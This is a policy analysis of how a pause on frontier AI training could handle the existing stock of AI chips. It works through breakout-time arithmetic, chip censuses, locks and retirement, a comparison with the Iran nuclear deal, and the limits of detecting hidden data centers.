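# Consolidating, monitoring and retiring existing AI chips during a pause on frontier training

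## The existing stock of AI chips and why a pause must deal with it

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed agreement under which governments would temporarily forbid training AI models beyond a certain size or capability. Most versions work through hardware, because training one of the most capable ("frontier") models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and chips are easier to find and count than ideas or software. But millions of these chips are already in data centers and would still be there after a pause began. Consolidating, monitoring and retiring them means gathering them in places that foreign inspectors can enter, checking what they run, and permanently taking some out of use. No government has done any of this with AI chips, so the evidence consists of proposals, engineering estimates, arithmetic and precedents from other fields.

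### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for neural networks, which require an enormous number of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The chip performs many of these at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same kind of work. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, an H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

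These chips are used for training and inference. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights after each step. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. He concludes that a pause has to act at the training stage, because once a dangerous model exists, small clusters anywhere can run it, and a state may have no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

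The size of a training run is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, that of xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If an H100 sustains about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed during training, it performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and would need about 40,000 years to complete a run of that size. A hundred thousand H100s would need a little under five months if working together did not slow them down.

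Getting the chips to work together is the hard part. Each chip handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can start. They exchange data constantly, so a slow link leaves expensive processors idle. This is why frontier developers put so many chips in one place and join them with very fast connections, called the interconnect. It is also why a chip that is useless for frontier training on its own can matter a lot when it is one of a hundred thousand.

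Because AI chips differ so much in computing power, analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, so it can overstate real performance or misjudge how two chips compare in practice.

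### How large the installed base is

The world's installed base of AI chips at the end of 2025 was about 20.2 million H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce an AI agreement, takes this number from Epoch AI but gives it as 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", which suggests physical chips. The number is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, because the study attributes 1.12 million to China. In the production table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Huawei's chips and the models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market add up to about 3 million physical units but only 1.1 million H100-equivalents, since most of them are weak. The two units are easy to confuse because the worldwide physical count is also near 20 million.

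The same table can also be split by designer. Its rows run only to about the end of October 2025 for Nvidia and Google and to September for AMD, so the sum is somewhat below the year-end total.

| Designer | Physical chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
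| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 100% |

Capacity is also unevenly spread within the stock. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the newest generation in the table, make up about one in eight physical chips but more than a third of all capacity. Inspectors would cover far more capacity by starting with those 2.5 million chips than by starting with the oldest ones.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American "hyperscalers" that build data centers on the largest scale, held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, with nearly 4 million of those in its own TPUs. To reach most of the stock, a government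 would at first need to deal with only a handful of companies. The rest is more scattered and includes chips whose owner is unknown.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to the cloud companies. Ownership also doesn't show where a chip is, since American firms commonly build data centers abroad. Inspectors need to know which building a chip is in, and they cannot learn that from an estimate based on sales figures.

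Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.12 million on record raises China's share to nearly 9%. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of its latest findings from late 2026, uses a different method based on customs and production data. It reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two results for China are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the smuggling range is wide enough that the agreement could be partly luck.

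Epoch AI estimates all these totals largely from company revenues, and the upper end of most of its intervals is about twice the lower end. The estimates cover five chip designers, count chips on delivery even though some wait weeks or months for installation, and do not subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

The stock has also grown a good deal since the end of 2025, and it gets much larger with every year that a pause is delayed. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the whole stock grew at that rate, it would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, though no published count confirms this extrapolation. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025.

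### How a fixed stock becomes more dangerous

A pause could stop the growth by halting chip production. This would be easier than dealing with existing chips, since a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett judges new chips easier to track than those already sold, as do Koopmanschap and Barten. But halting production would leave the existing chips in place, and their usefulness changes over time.

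The reason is that algorithmic efficiency improves. As researchers find better methods, training a model to a given capability takes fewer FLOP. Suppose a forbidden model takes 90,000 H100s five months to train at the start of a pause, and methods improve threefold each year, the low end of the 3- to 60-fold range that Barnett cites. Training it in five months would then take 30,000 H100s after one year, 10,000 after two and about 3,300 after three.

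With no new chips, the original 90,000 can do after two years what 810,000 could have done at the start. Their effective compute, meaning physical computing multiplied by the gain in efficiency, has grown ninefold. This unused potential is the overhang. Efficiency might well improve more slowly during an actual pause, particularly if governments also restricted research, as Barnett thinks they would have to for any pause longer than a few months. Slower progress would delay the build-up of the overhang but would not prevent it.

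Wear would eventually shrink the stock of existing chips, but probably not fast enough to cancel a threefold yearly gain. AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though how many is disputed. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, but chips drop out of frontier training because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. If a pause stops newer chips from arriving, the old ones will remain the best available until they physically fail.

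A violator could use the overhang while the pause is still in force. A government might do this secretly, with undeclared chips, or openly, by taking over a data center on its own soil and expelling the inspectors. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025, about 200,000 H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training run in roughly ten weeks on the assumptions used above, if the chips were in one place and ran without losses. With better methods, they would produce a more capable model in the same time. The danger depends on how many chips the violator can obtain and how soon others notice.

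Even if a regime is excellent at catching cheats, the overhang could cause a sudden leap in capability when the pause ends. Every owner would then be allowed to resume training immediately, with their surviving chips and several years of better methods. Each would have reason to hurry, because the others could start the same day. Cameras and inspectors would be of little help, since their mandate lapses with the pause. A smaller stock of chips would reduce the leap, and so would an agreement to release the chips in stages.

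### Four things to do with a chip

The mildest option is to keep the chip running under monitoring. Its owner can still use it for permitted work and earn money from it, but the chip keeps its full training potential. Koopmanschap and Barten say monitoring might involve tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, security functions on the chip itself, and reruns of declared work to check that the results match. They expect this to be enough to stop violations inside monitored facilities, partly because the power to a whole site could be cut as a fallback. That fallback depends on how much access inspectors have to the site.

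A chip whose fast connections are limited to a few neighbours can still run many finished models, but it contributes little to a large training run. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions of this kind. How long the effect lasts depends on how hard the links are to restore and whether researchers find ways to train over slower ones.

Sealing goes further by requiring the owner to switch the chip off or disconnect it, and inspectors verify that it stays that way. Barnett treats this as a last resort for when states do not trust the monitoring, because it gives up the economic benefit of inference. Because the hardware stays intact, sealing appeals to owners who hope to use it again, but a sealed chip also adds almost as much as a running one to the rush at the end of a pause.

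Retirement permanently takes a chip out of use by disabling or destroying it, with verification. It is the only one of the four that shrinks the stock, and the only one whose effect outlasts the agreement, since an owner who wants the capacity back has to buy a new chip. It is also the hardest to ask of governments, because a government that retires its chips loses their peaceful uses along with the dangerous ones and cannot reverse the decision if its rivals fail to follow.

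The eight proposals combine these options differently, and no state has put any of them into practice. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and is the only one that would gather chips into monitored facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), would set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP and cap chip production. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues (2025), would require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, ban runs above 10²⁷, and provide for kill-switches. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has the same two training limits but would cap processing speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, compared with 10¹⁹ in *A Narrow Path*. The remaining four, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025), Baker and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart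 (2025), focus on verification methods and do not specify a training limit.

The bans' training limits thus differ by a factor of a thousand. Grok 4's training run would have been illegal under the two stricter texts, but the training limits in the other two would have allowed it with a licence.

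## Setting a target for breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a decision to violate the pause and the completion of a forbidden training run. Governments would need to agree on a target early, because it determines how much time they would have to notice a violation and stop it. A one-year target, for instance, limits how many usable chips each party may keep, how easy those chips may be to misuse, and how long inspectors may take to report a suspected violation.

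### The steps of a breakout

A violator has to decide to break the agreement, assemble a team, and take control of enough chips, openly or in secret. If inspectors have locked the chips or cut the links between them, its engineers have to unlock or reconnect them. The engineers then have to train the model and do post-training, which is further training on narrower material, such as worked problems and human ratings, to make the model useful.

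Breakout time is at most the sum of these steps:

breakout time ≤ decision + taking control + unlocking and reconnecting + training + post-training

Breakout time is less than the sum of the times for each step if the violator can do some of the steps at once. A team could write its training software, test it on a small cluster and gather its data long before it touched any locked chips.

Outsiders can see some steps much more easily than others. A secret decision may leave no trace, whereas the expulsion of inspectors from a data center is obvious within hours. Other governments can use only the breakout time that remains once they first see that something is wrong.

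### How long training takes

Training is the easiest step to calculate:

training time = run size ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Run size is the total number of FLOP needed to train the forbidden model, and it falls as algorithmic efficiency improves. Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. The figures below are again based on 40% utilization for an H100, which is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

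A million H100-equivalents would therefore need about 1.25 million seconds, or 15 days, to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. The table gives the times for other numbers of chips and for a run ten times as large.

| H100-equivalents | Share of a stock of 20 million | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 100% | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 million | 5% | 15 days | 5 months |
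| 400,000 | 2% | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 5 months | 4 years |
| 40,000 | 0.2% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4 years | 40 years |

The top row is only a theoretical limit, since nobody could join 20 million chips in hundreds of buildings into one training run. The 40,000-chip row matters most. If the training step alone has to last a year, a violator must not be able to obtain more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

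These figures depend on the assumed speed of each chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a more pessimistic assumption in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip. Developers might reach that speed by training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. At that speed, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of 2.5, and the one-year limit would fall from 40,000 chips to 16,000.

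The longest times in the table are also less reassuring than they look, because a violator can wait for better methods before starting. If methods improved threefold each year, a violator with 10,000 chips could wait 16 months and then complete the smaller run in another 11, taking about two and a quarter years in total instead of four. Waiting saves almost no time when the run would take a year or less.

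### How large the forbidden run would be

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is the newest frontier model with any public figures on its training run. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-author of a proposal for a ten-year pause, told Nautilus that training it probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days without citing a source.

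Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a post quoted in Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* that the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line. Soha takes the post to mean 100,000 complete systems of 72 chips each. That can't be right, because 100,000 systems would draw 14 gigawatts at Infobae's figure of about 140 kilowatts each. Infobae puts the demand of 400,000 chips, which might fill the entire Texas site, at only 1.2 gigawatts.

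None of these accounts gives the size of the run in FLOP, but it can be roughly estimated from the hardware. If a Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, then 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in six months, or 1.5 to 3 times the size of Grok 4's run. This estimate is probably too high for the main training run, since developers also use such a cluster for experiments and restarts.

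The run in the table's last column may not be far off either. According to Infobae, Huang expects the next stage of training to use 400,000 chips at once. That is about a million H100-equivalents, which could complete 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in five months. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by Fithian's co-authors, similarly estimates that training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The formula gives 16 months for a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run on 300,000 H100-equivalents.

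Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports Epoch AI's finding that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Delaying the pause would therefore make the newest frontier run harder to repeat, even though the stock of chips would also grow.

But a violator may not need a run as large as the newest one. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous model, and that its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble that runs below it are too small to produce one with the data and methods that existed before the agreement. If breakout meant completing any run above that limit, a target of one year for the training step would allow a violator only about 80 H100s. Negotiators would have to choose the run size without good evidence, and that choice changes the answer by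 far more than any uncertainty about chip speed or utilization.

### How far the stock would have to fall

Retiring chips lengthens only the training step, and it does so slowly at first. In theory, all 20 million chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in 17 hours. Retiring 90% of them would raise this to a week, and retiring 99% would raise it to ten weeks. The training step would reach a year only if the parties retired 99.8%.

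The cuts would also have to be deep within each country, because breakout time depends on how many chips a single violator can reach. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to China could complete Grok 4's run in about 13 days if they were all in one place, and China would have to give up more than 96% of them to reach a one-year training step. The United States would have to give up a larger share, because Google's 5 million H100-equivalents could complete the same run in three days, and a government that broke the agreement openly could take over several companies at once.

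For a larger forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator with 400,000 H100-equivalents would still need a year. Those chips are 2% of the stock, so retirement alone would still have to remove 98%. Governments seem unlikely to accept either figure at the start of a pause, when nearly all the chips are still earning money from permitted inference.

Locks on the chips can delay a violator as much as cutting the number of chips would, while letting each party keep many more of them. If undoing the locks and restoring the links takes six months, the violator loses as much time as it would by training on only 80,000 chips. Suppose the target breakout time is one year and post-training takes a month. With six months of locks, a party could keep about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take five months to do the training. If the locks held for eleven months and post-training took only two weeks,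 the party could keep about a million.

Relying heavily on locks carries a different risk: unlike retirement, a lock can be undone, and a technique for defeating it might work on every chip of the same model. The delay could then shrink from six months to two weeks without anyone outside noticing, and the million locked chips would need only another 15 days. Unless the stock is also reduced, the whole target depends on locks that have never been tested against a determined government.

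Early detection leaves more of the breakout time for a response. If a breakout takes a year, detecting it after one month rather than ten leaves eleven months to act instead of two. Faster detection can therefore make up for a shorter breakout time, and it costs chip owners much less than retiring their chips.

### How the Iran deal reached one year

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best-known agreement built around a breakout time. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The American negotiators wanted those limits to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated that Iran was two to three months away before the deal.

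The calculation for centrifuges has the same form as the one for chips. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). The SWU needed for one bomb correspond to the run size, and the number of centrifuges multiplied by the yearly output of each corresponds to computing speed.

A rough calculation comes close to the Iran deal's breakout time of one year. By convention, a bomb requires 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and enriching natural uranium to produce that much at weapons grade takes around 5,000 SWU. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, which each provide roughly 0.8 SWU a year. Together they would provide about 4,000 SWU a year, so they would need 15 months. But Iran could start from uranium that it had already partly enriched. The deal limited this stockpile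 to 300 kilograms at 3.67% enrichment. Using it would have saved about 900 SWU and cut the time to about a year.

The limit on the stockpile was as important as the limit on centrifuges. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. With that stockpile, the same 5,060 centrifuges could have made the material for a bomb in three or four months, because most of the effort in enrichment goes into the early stages. Iran therefore had to ship out or dilute about 98% of its stockpile, but it removed only about two thirds of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. The removed centrifuges were put into storage and were still available after the United States left the deal in 2018.

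The one-year figure applied to uranium at known sites. It left out the time needed to build a weapon, which gave the other governments some margin. It also left out secret enrichment plants. To make such plants harder to supply, the deal required monitoring of Iran's uranium mines and mills for 25 years and of its centrifuge part production for 20 years.

An AI agreement could use the same reasoning, but it would start from a much worse position. Iran would have needed months to break out even before it removed any centrifuges, whereas the largest owners of AI chips could, by the arithmetic above, repeat a frontier training run in days. Removing two thirds of its centrifuges was a major concession for Iran, but the same cut to Google's chips would lengthen its breakout time only from three days to nine.

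### Would two to three years be safer?

A proposal published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026 applies the Iranian model to an AI pause and calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. It measures the time until a violator has an AI system that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons, rather than the time until a training run of a given size. The proposal would limit the capability of permitted models so that a skilled and well-funded team would need the full two or three years to reach that level.

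The target is three years mainly to leave a margin for error. AI progress is hard to predict, and the author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. This margin seems sensible for an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The plan needs at least one year because governments and international bodies react slowly. It is less clear whether anyone could meet the target, and the author raises two of the difficulties.

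AI progress accelerates because existing models help researchers build the next ones. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system may therefore take much less time than the fifth before it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this acceleration mathematically, from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a developer at full speed takes 18 months to cross that range, spending 15 months on the first half and three on the second.

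If models were frozen at the halfway point, a violator working at full speed could thus reach the end of the range in only three months. Even if they were frozen at the start, it would take 18 months, which is still less than two years. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the rate of acceleration himself, so the model illustrates how a threshold could fail but is not evidence that it would.

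A violator under a pause would have fewer chips, however, so it would not advance at full speed. In Gan's model, the pace of research rises only with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so a violator with 1% of the chips would advance at a tenth of full speed rather than a hundredth. If so, cutting the stock of chips would delay research much less than it would delay a single large training run.

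This can also work in favour of the longer target. By the proposal's estimate, the industry is one to two years away from fully self-improving AI at the current rate of progress. If that is right and the square-root rule holds, a violator with a quarter of the industry's research computing would need two to four years to get there. That 75% cut in computing is far milder than the 99.8% cut needed to stretch out a repeat of Grok 4's training run. But the two-to-four-year figure rests on one person's guess about how far away a dangerous system is, and on an exponent that nobody has measured for this purpose.

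Existing model weights also shorten breakout time. The run size in the formula is the compute needed to train a model from scratch, but a violator that holds a frontier model's weights can continue training from there and needs only the additional FLOP to reach the forbidden model. Models whose weights anyone can download are an estimated six to eight months behind the best closed ones. No agreement can recall those weights, so any violator can start from them.

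To lengthen breakout time, the author suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The permitted level could fall further if someone leaked a more efficient training method. In Iran, the equivalent of these weights was partly enriched uranium, which inspectors could weigh and watch leave the country. Inspectors could not get the same assurance about weights. Barnett points out that those of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

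A cautious calculation would therefore assume that each party still has a copy of the best model it ever trained. Deleting the official copies would still make these models harder for thieves and smaller groups to obtain, but it should not count towards a government's breakout time. That leaves chip limits, locks and research restrictions as the only ways to reach a breakout time of two or three years. If all of the delay had to come from the time needed to repeat Grok 4's training run, the limit would be 20,000 H100-equivalents for two years and about 13,000 for three. These figures make no allowance for a violator that waits for better methods.

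### The time needed to detect and respond

A breakout time is long enough if other governments can detect the violation and respond before the violator finishes. Detection includes judging whether the evidence is serious, which can take longer than collecting it. Gan recounts that the American government, in a 1989 assessment of how to verify the START nuclear arms treaty, similarly distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

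An open breakout is detected immediately. If a government expels the inspectors from a large data center, nearly all the time until it finishes training is available for a response. But the government may then have a million chips or more, and it needs only to undo the locks and train for two weeks. If the response takes six months to organise, the locks must hold for more than five months. Cutting off the site's power would be quicker, unless the government also controls the power plant.

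Secret breakouts use fewer chips and take longer, and most of that time may pass before anyone notices. Fithian thinks the scale makes secrecy difficult, because a violator would have to keep more than 100,000 chips busy for months while pretending to use them for something else. This is a good argument about chips that inspectors know of, but it is weaker for chips that never entered a declared facility, because their owner has nobody to deceive from day to day.

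The number of missing chips could easily exceed the one-year limit of 40,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement, Plan A, that would have the United States and China bring their chips into inspected data centers. The project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% of a stock of 20 million would be 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than seven times the limit. A single violator with all of them in one place could repeat Grok 4's run in seven weeks, or complete a run ten times larger in 16 months. In practice, the missing chips would probably belong to many owners.

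The comments on *additional research for plan a* give a higher estimate, in which the median secret project has 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any allowance for detection. That is less than 1% of the world stock of around 200 million by 2029 in Plan A's scenario, but it is enough to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners work hard to conceal them. The one-year limit for a run of Grok 4's size falls within that range, so a hidden site might be large enough to break out within a year, or within five months if it had 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their study does not cover how governments would respond after finding such a site, although the response could easily take longer than the search.

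Gan's model shows how a standard that is adequate at the start of a pause can fail later. In the model, two countries stop advancing their AI systems, and the one that is behind then secretly resumes. Breakout here means catching up with the leader's frozen position. This takes 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspectors who need ten months to detect a violation would therefore catch cheating that began on the first day before breakout, but not cheating that began a year later.

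Breakout time shrinks in the model because computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. Halting chip production would remove that cause, but more efficient methods would still shorten breakout time by raising effective compute. Maintaining a target of one year therefore requires limits that tighten over time, through fewer chips, stronger locks or faster inspections.

Gan also calculates that deterring cheating takes far less monitoring than preventing it. With a 12-month window and his assumed payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a secret breakout, but a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would have to detect violations after five months on average instead of 31. In Gan's example, that would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would be willing to pay for.

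## Counting and registering the chips

A limit on each party's chips is useful only if the other parties can find out how many it has and where they are. This would require a census, followed by a register listing every AI chip by serial number and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare call for a register of chip locations, but no government has compiled one.

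### How a census would work

Owners would first declare the model, serial number and building of each chip. Deciding who has to declare a chip can be complicated. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may own a cluster jointly with a data center developer or outside investors, or may have pledged it to a lender as collateral. The agreement would have to make one company responsible for each chip. Declarations would also have to cover chips awaiting installation and the makers' unsold stock.

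Governments would then compare the declarations with records kept by others. The makers' sales records matter most, because removing the declared serial numbers from the list of those sold leaves a list of missing chips. Governments would then know how many chips were missing, even if they didn't know where they were. Some of the missing chips would turn out to have been scrapped, and their owners would have to prove it.

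Public estimates cannot replace the makers' own lists because, according to Epoch AI, companies do not disclose exact sales for most types of chip. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overestimated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from those of "other" owners. An error of that size is tolerable in a study of market trends but not in a census, since that much computing power could repeat Grok 4's training run in 15 days.

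Customs records can expose gaps when the exporting and importing countries share them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Regulators can also check tax returns and loan contracts, because companies write off their chips and borrow against them. Electricity meters provide another check. An AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a reading well above twice the rated power of the declared chips may mean that the owner has not declared them all.

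Inspectors would visit a sample of sites and read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips at each. If 1% of the entries for a building are false, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, whether the building holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. A mismatch would lead to a full count. These checks cannot reveal undeclared buildings, because inspectors would choose sites only from the declared list.

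Comparing the number of chips a company imports with the number at its sites might reveal a gap, as it did for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove that anyone diverted them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Under a census, Megaspeed would have to show where they are.

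*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who has them and what they are used for. All of these methods could be in place within about a year, and American export officials, the exporters themselves or accredited auditors could carry them out. The methods could also help monitor an international agreement, though rival governments would then have to trust whoever did the checks.

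That trust would be hardest to establish for chips made by a country's own companies. Nvidia's records could help China check an American declaration only if China trusted them, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's records. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem of mutual verification out of their analysis.

### How complete the count must be

A hundred thousand H100-equivalents are about 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025, but they could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months. A census that found 99% of the stock would miss about 200,000. The table shows how long the missing chips would take to repeat that run if one violator had them all in one place. It also covers a stock of 50 million, which the world may reach by the end of 2026.

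| Share of stock counted | Missing from 20 million | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Missing from 50 million | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 million | 15 days | 2.5 million | 6 days |
| 99% | 200,000 | 10 weeks | 500,000 | 4 weeks |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 5 months | 250,000 | 8 weeks |
| 99.8% | 40,000 | 1 year | 100,000 | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 2 years | 50,000 | 9.5 months |

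As the stock of chips grows, a census that misses the same percentage misses more chips. A census accurate enough for a one-year breakout time at the end of 2025 would allow a five-month breakout time at the end of 2026.

The accuracy required also differs between countries. If 72% of the stock is in the United States, as Epoch AI's customs data suggest, then 100,000 H100-equivalents are 0.7% of the chips there, compared with about 9% of the 1.12 million on record for China. American officials would therefore have to account for their chips far more precisely than Chinese officials to give the other side the same assurance, at least before counting smuggled chips.

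These are all worst cases. If the gaps came from clerical errors and lost records, the missing chips would belong to many owners, who would have to pool them to train a frontier model. A government that deliberately held back 80,000 chips would not have to do this. A census that missed 2% of the stock at random could therefore be safer than one that missed 0.4%, all of it held by one government. Negotiators would do better to limit how many chips any one party could hold back than to aim for an overall percentage.

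### How far detection reaches

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: stopping people from using monitored chips to break the rules, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. For each, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. Better training methods make smaller clusters dangerous, so the threshold has to fall during a pause and enforcement has to reach smaller and smaller sites.

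They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the threshold fell, because searchers can find a hidden data center only by the traces it leaves, and smaller data centers leave fewer. Inspectors at a monitored site check each chip individually, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but not impossible. New chips come from a handful of factories, and governments could halt production if they lost track of it. A secret chip factory, if it became possible to build one, would be larger and easier to find than the data centers that mattered at the same threshold.

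Public records show far more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents (15.7 million) to an owning company, but the facilities it has located hold only 15%. It looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources, so a government using legal powers should find many more. There is less information on China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, partly because so little of the country's infrastructure is visible from outside.

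Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents without a named company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to smaller cloud companies, other businesses, laboratories and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because a cluster that size would have 25 times the chips needed to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year.

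Satellites can find large sites without the host government's help. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A data center of that size needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on a small building, while a smaller one's cooling looks like that of many other commercial buildings. Newer chips provide more computing for the same power. A system of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could run the equivalent of nearly 13,000 H100s.

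The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one program, which Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centers in satellite images. In his tests, the program found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. On the other hand, they assume the owner is not hiding the site. They think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but perhaps not impossible.

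There are few enough large data centers for inspectors to visit them all. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was probably too low even then. If the threshold were one megawatt, there could be as many as 30,000. Electricity records can shorten the list of suspicious buildings, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large and steady load. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

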